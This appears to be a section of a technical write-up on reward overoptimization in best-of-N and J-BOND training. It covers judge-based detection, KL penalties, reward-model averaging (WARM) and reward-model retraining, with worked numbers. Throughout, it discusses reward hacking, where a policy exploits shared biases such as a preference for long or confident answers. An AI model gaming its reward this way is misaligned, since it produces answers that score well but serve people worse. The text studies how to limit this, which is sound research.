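A judge detects the decline late because the peak is flat. Suppose that at the peak the policy beats the reference policy 75% of the time, 25 points above an even split, and that this gain follows the curve in the worked example. With 500 prompts per test and independent errors, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A drop of two standard errors is 22% of the gain, and the policy would not lose that much until around round 14, twice as many rounds as it takes to reach the peak. The delay is fairly harmless if the developer has saved earlier checkpoints to go back to.

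Shared bias is a more serious problem. If the judge and the reward model both favor long or confident answers, both scores will rise while people like the answers less. Gao and colleagues similarly mention that, in their setup, even a perfect match with the gold model would not guarantee a match with what people want. Occasionally having people compare answers on a few hundred prompts would help check the judge.

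### A lasting pull towards the reference policy

J-BOND's own penalty, γ, slows compounding but never stops it. The mixed loop of Yang and colleagues settles at an effective n of λ/(λ−1) when λ exceeds 1, but large values are hard to target because the limit is so sensitive to λ. The limit is 147 at λ ≈ 1.007 and 101 at λ = 1.01. This loop works well only for developers who want a small effective n, such as 2 or 3.

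We also shouldn't expect a pull toward the anchor to raise the peak. Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalties in reinforcement learning and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at the same KL but didn't measurably improve gold reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

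InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N, penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. Its true reward provably doesn't degrade as N grows. But someone still has to decide how far to trust the reward model when setting the regularization strength.

### Averaging reward models

WARM merges several reward models into one, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than with a single model. An ensemble has to run every model and combine their scores. Sessa and colleagues describe WARM as complementary to BOND.

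Averaging removes only the errors that differ between the models. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will share many others, such as a bias toward longer responses that the human annotators also had. Suppose half of the error variance is shared. Averaging an unlimited number of models would then only halve the variance, which divides the root-mean-square error by √2. In the worst-case bound above, one round of best-of-2 multiplies the possible error by the same factor, so averaging would offset just one more round.

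*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which reviews attempts to control overoptimization in best-of-N, cites work showing that ensembles also reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. WARM might do better or worse than an ensemble, but neither can correct a mistake that all the reward models make.

### Retraining the reward model

The most direct way to address the cause is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats such joint updating of the policy and its evaluator as one of three main approaches, along with richer rewards and limits on how far the policy drifts.

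Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, help explain why the answers should come from the current policy. They study comparisons where the preferred answer is the best of N draws and the rejected one is a separate draw. With unlimited data, the learned reward is the log ratio of the best-of-N distribution to the original one. For continuous rewards, this equals (N−1) times the log quantile, plus a constant.

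With N = 2 and comparisons drawn from the reference policy, answers at that policy's 99th and 99.9th percentiles have learned rewards that differ by only 0.009, which a reward model could easily get wrong. The difference grows to 1.16 if the comparisons come from a policy with an effective n of 128. New comparisons therefore teach the reward model to distinguish the answers that now matter. Pukdee and colleagues also recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

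Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula adds b · d · log k to the gold reward. The peak also moves k times further out in d, so a single retraining (k = 2) would shift it from 4 nats to 16. They assume that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances covered in each stage add up.

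The second assumption doesn't suit J-BOND. Its KL divergence grows roughly linearly, so the KL values of the stages add up, not their square roots. Two stages of 4 nats each would then take the policy to about 8 nats in total, and the benefit should be smaller than the formula predicts.

J-BOND doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so a developer can swap reward models mid-run without changing the other settings. The main drawback is the need for new comparison labels. If people provide them, each stage needs another round of annotation, and the answers become harder to tell apart as the policy improves. If another language model provides them, training will exploit that model's biases next.
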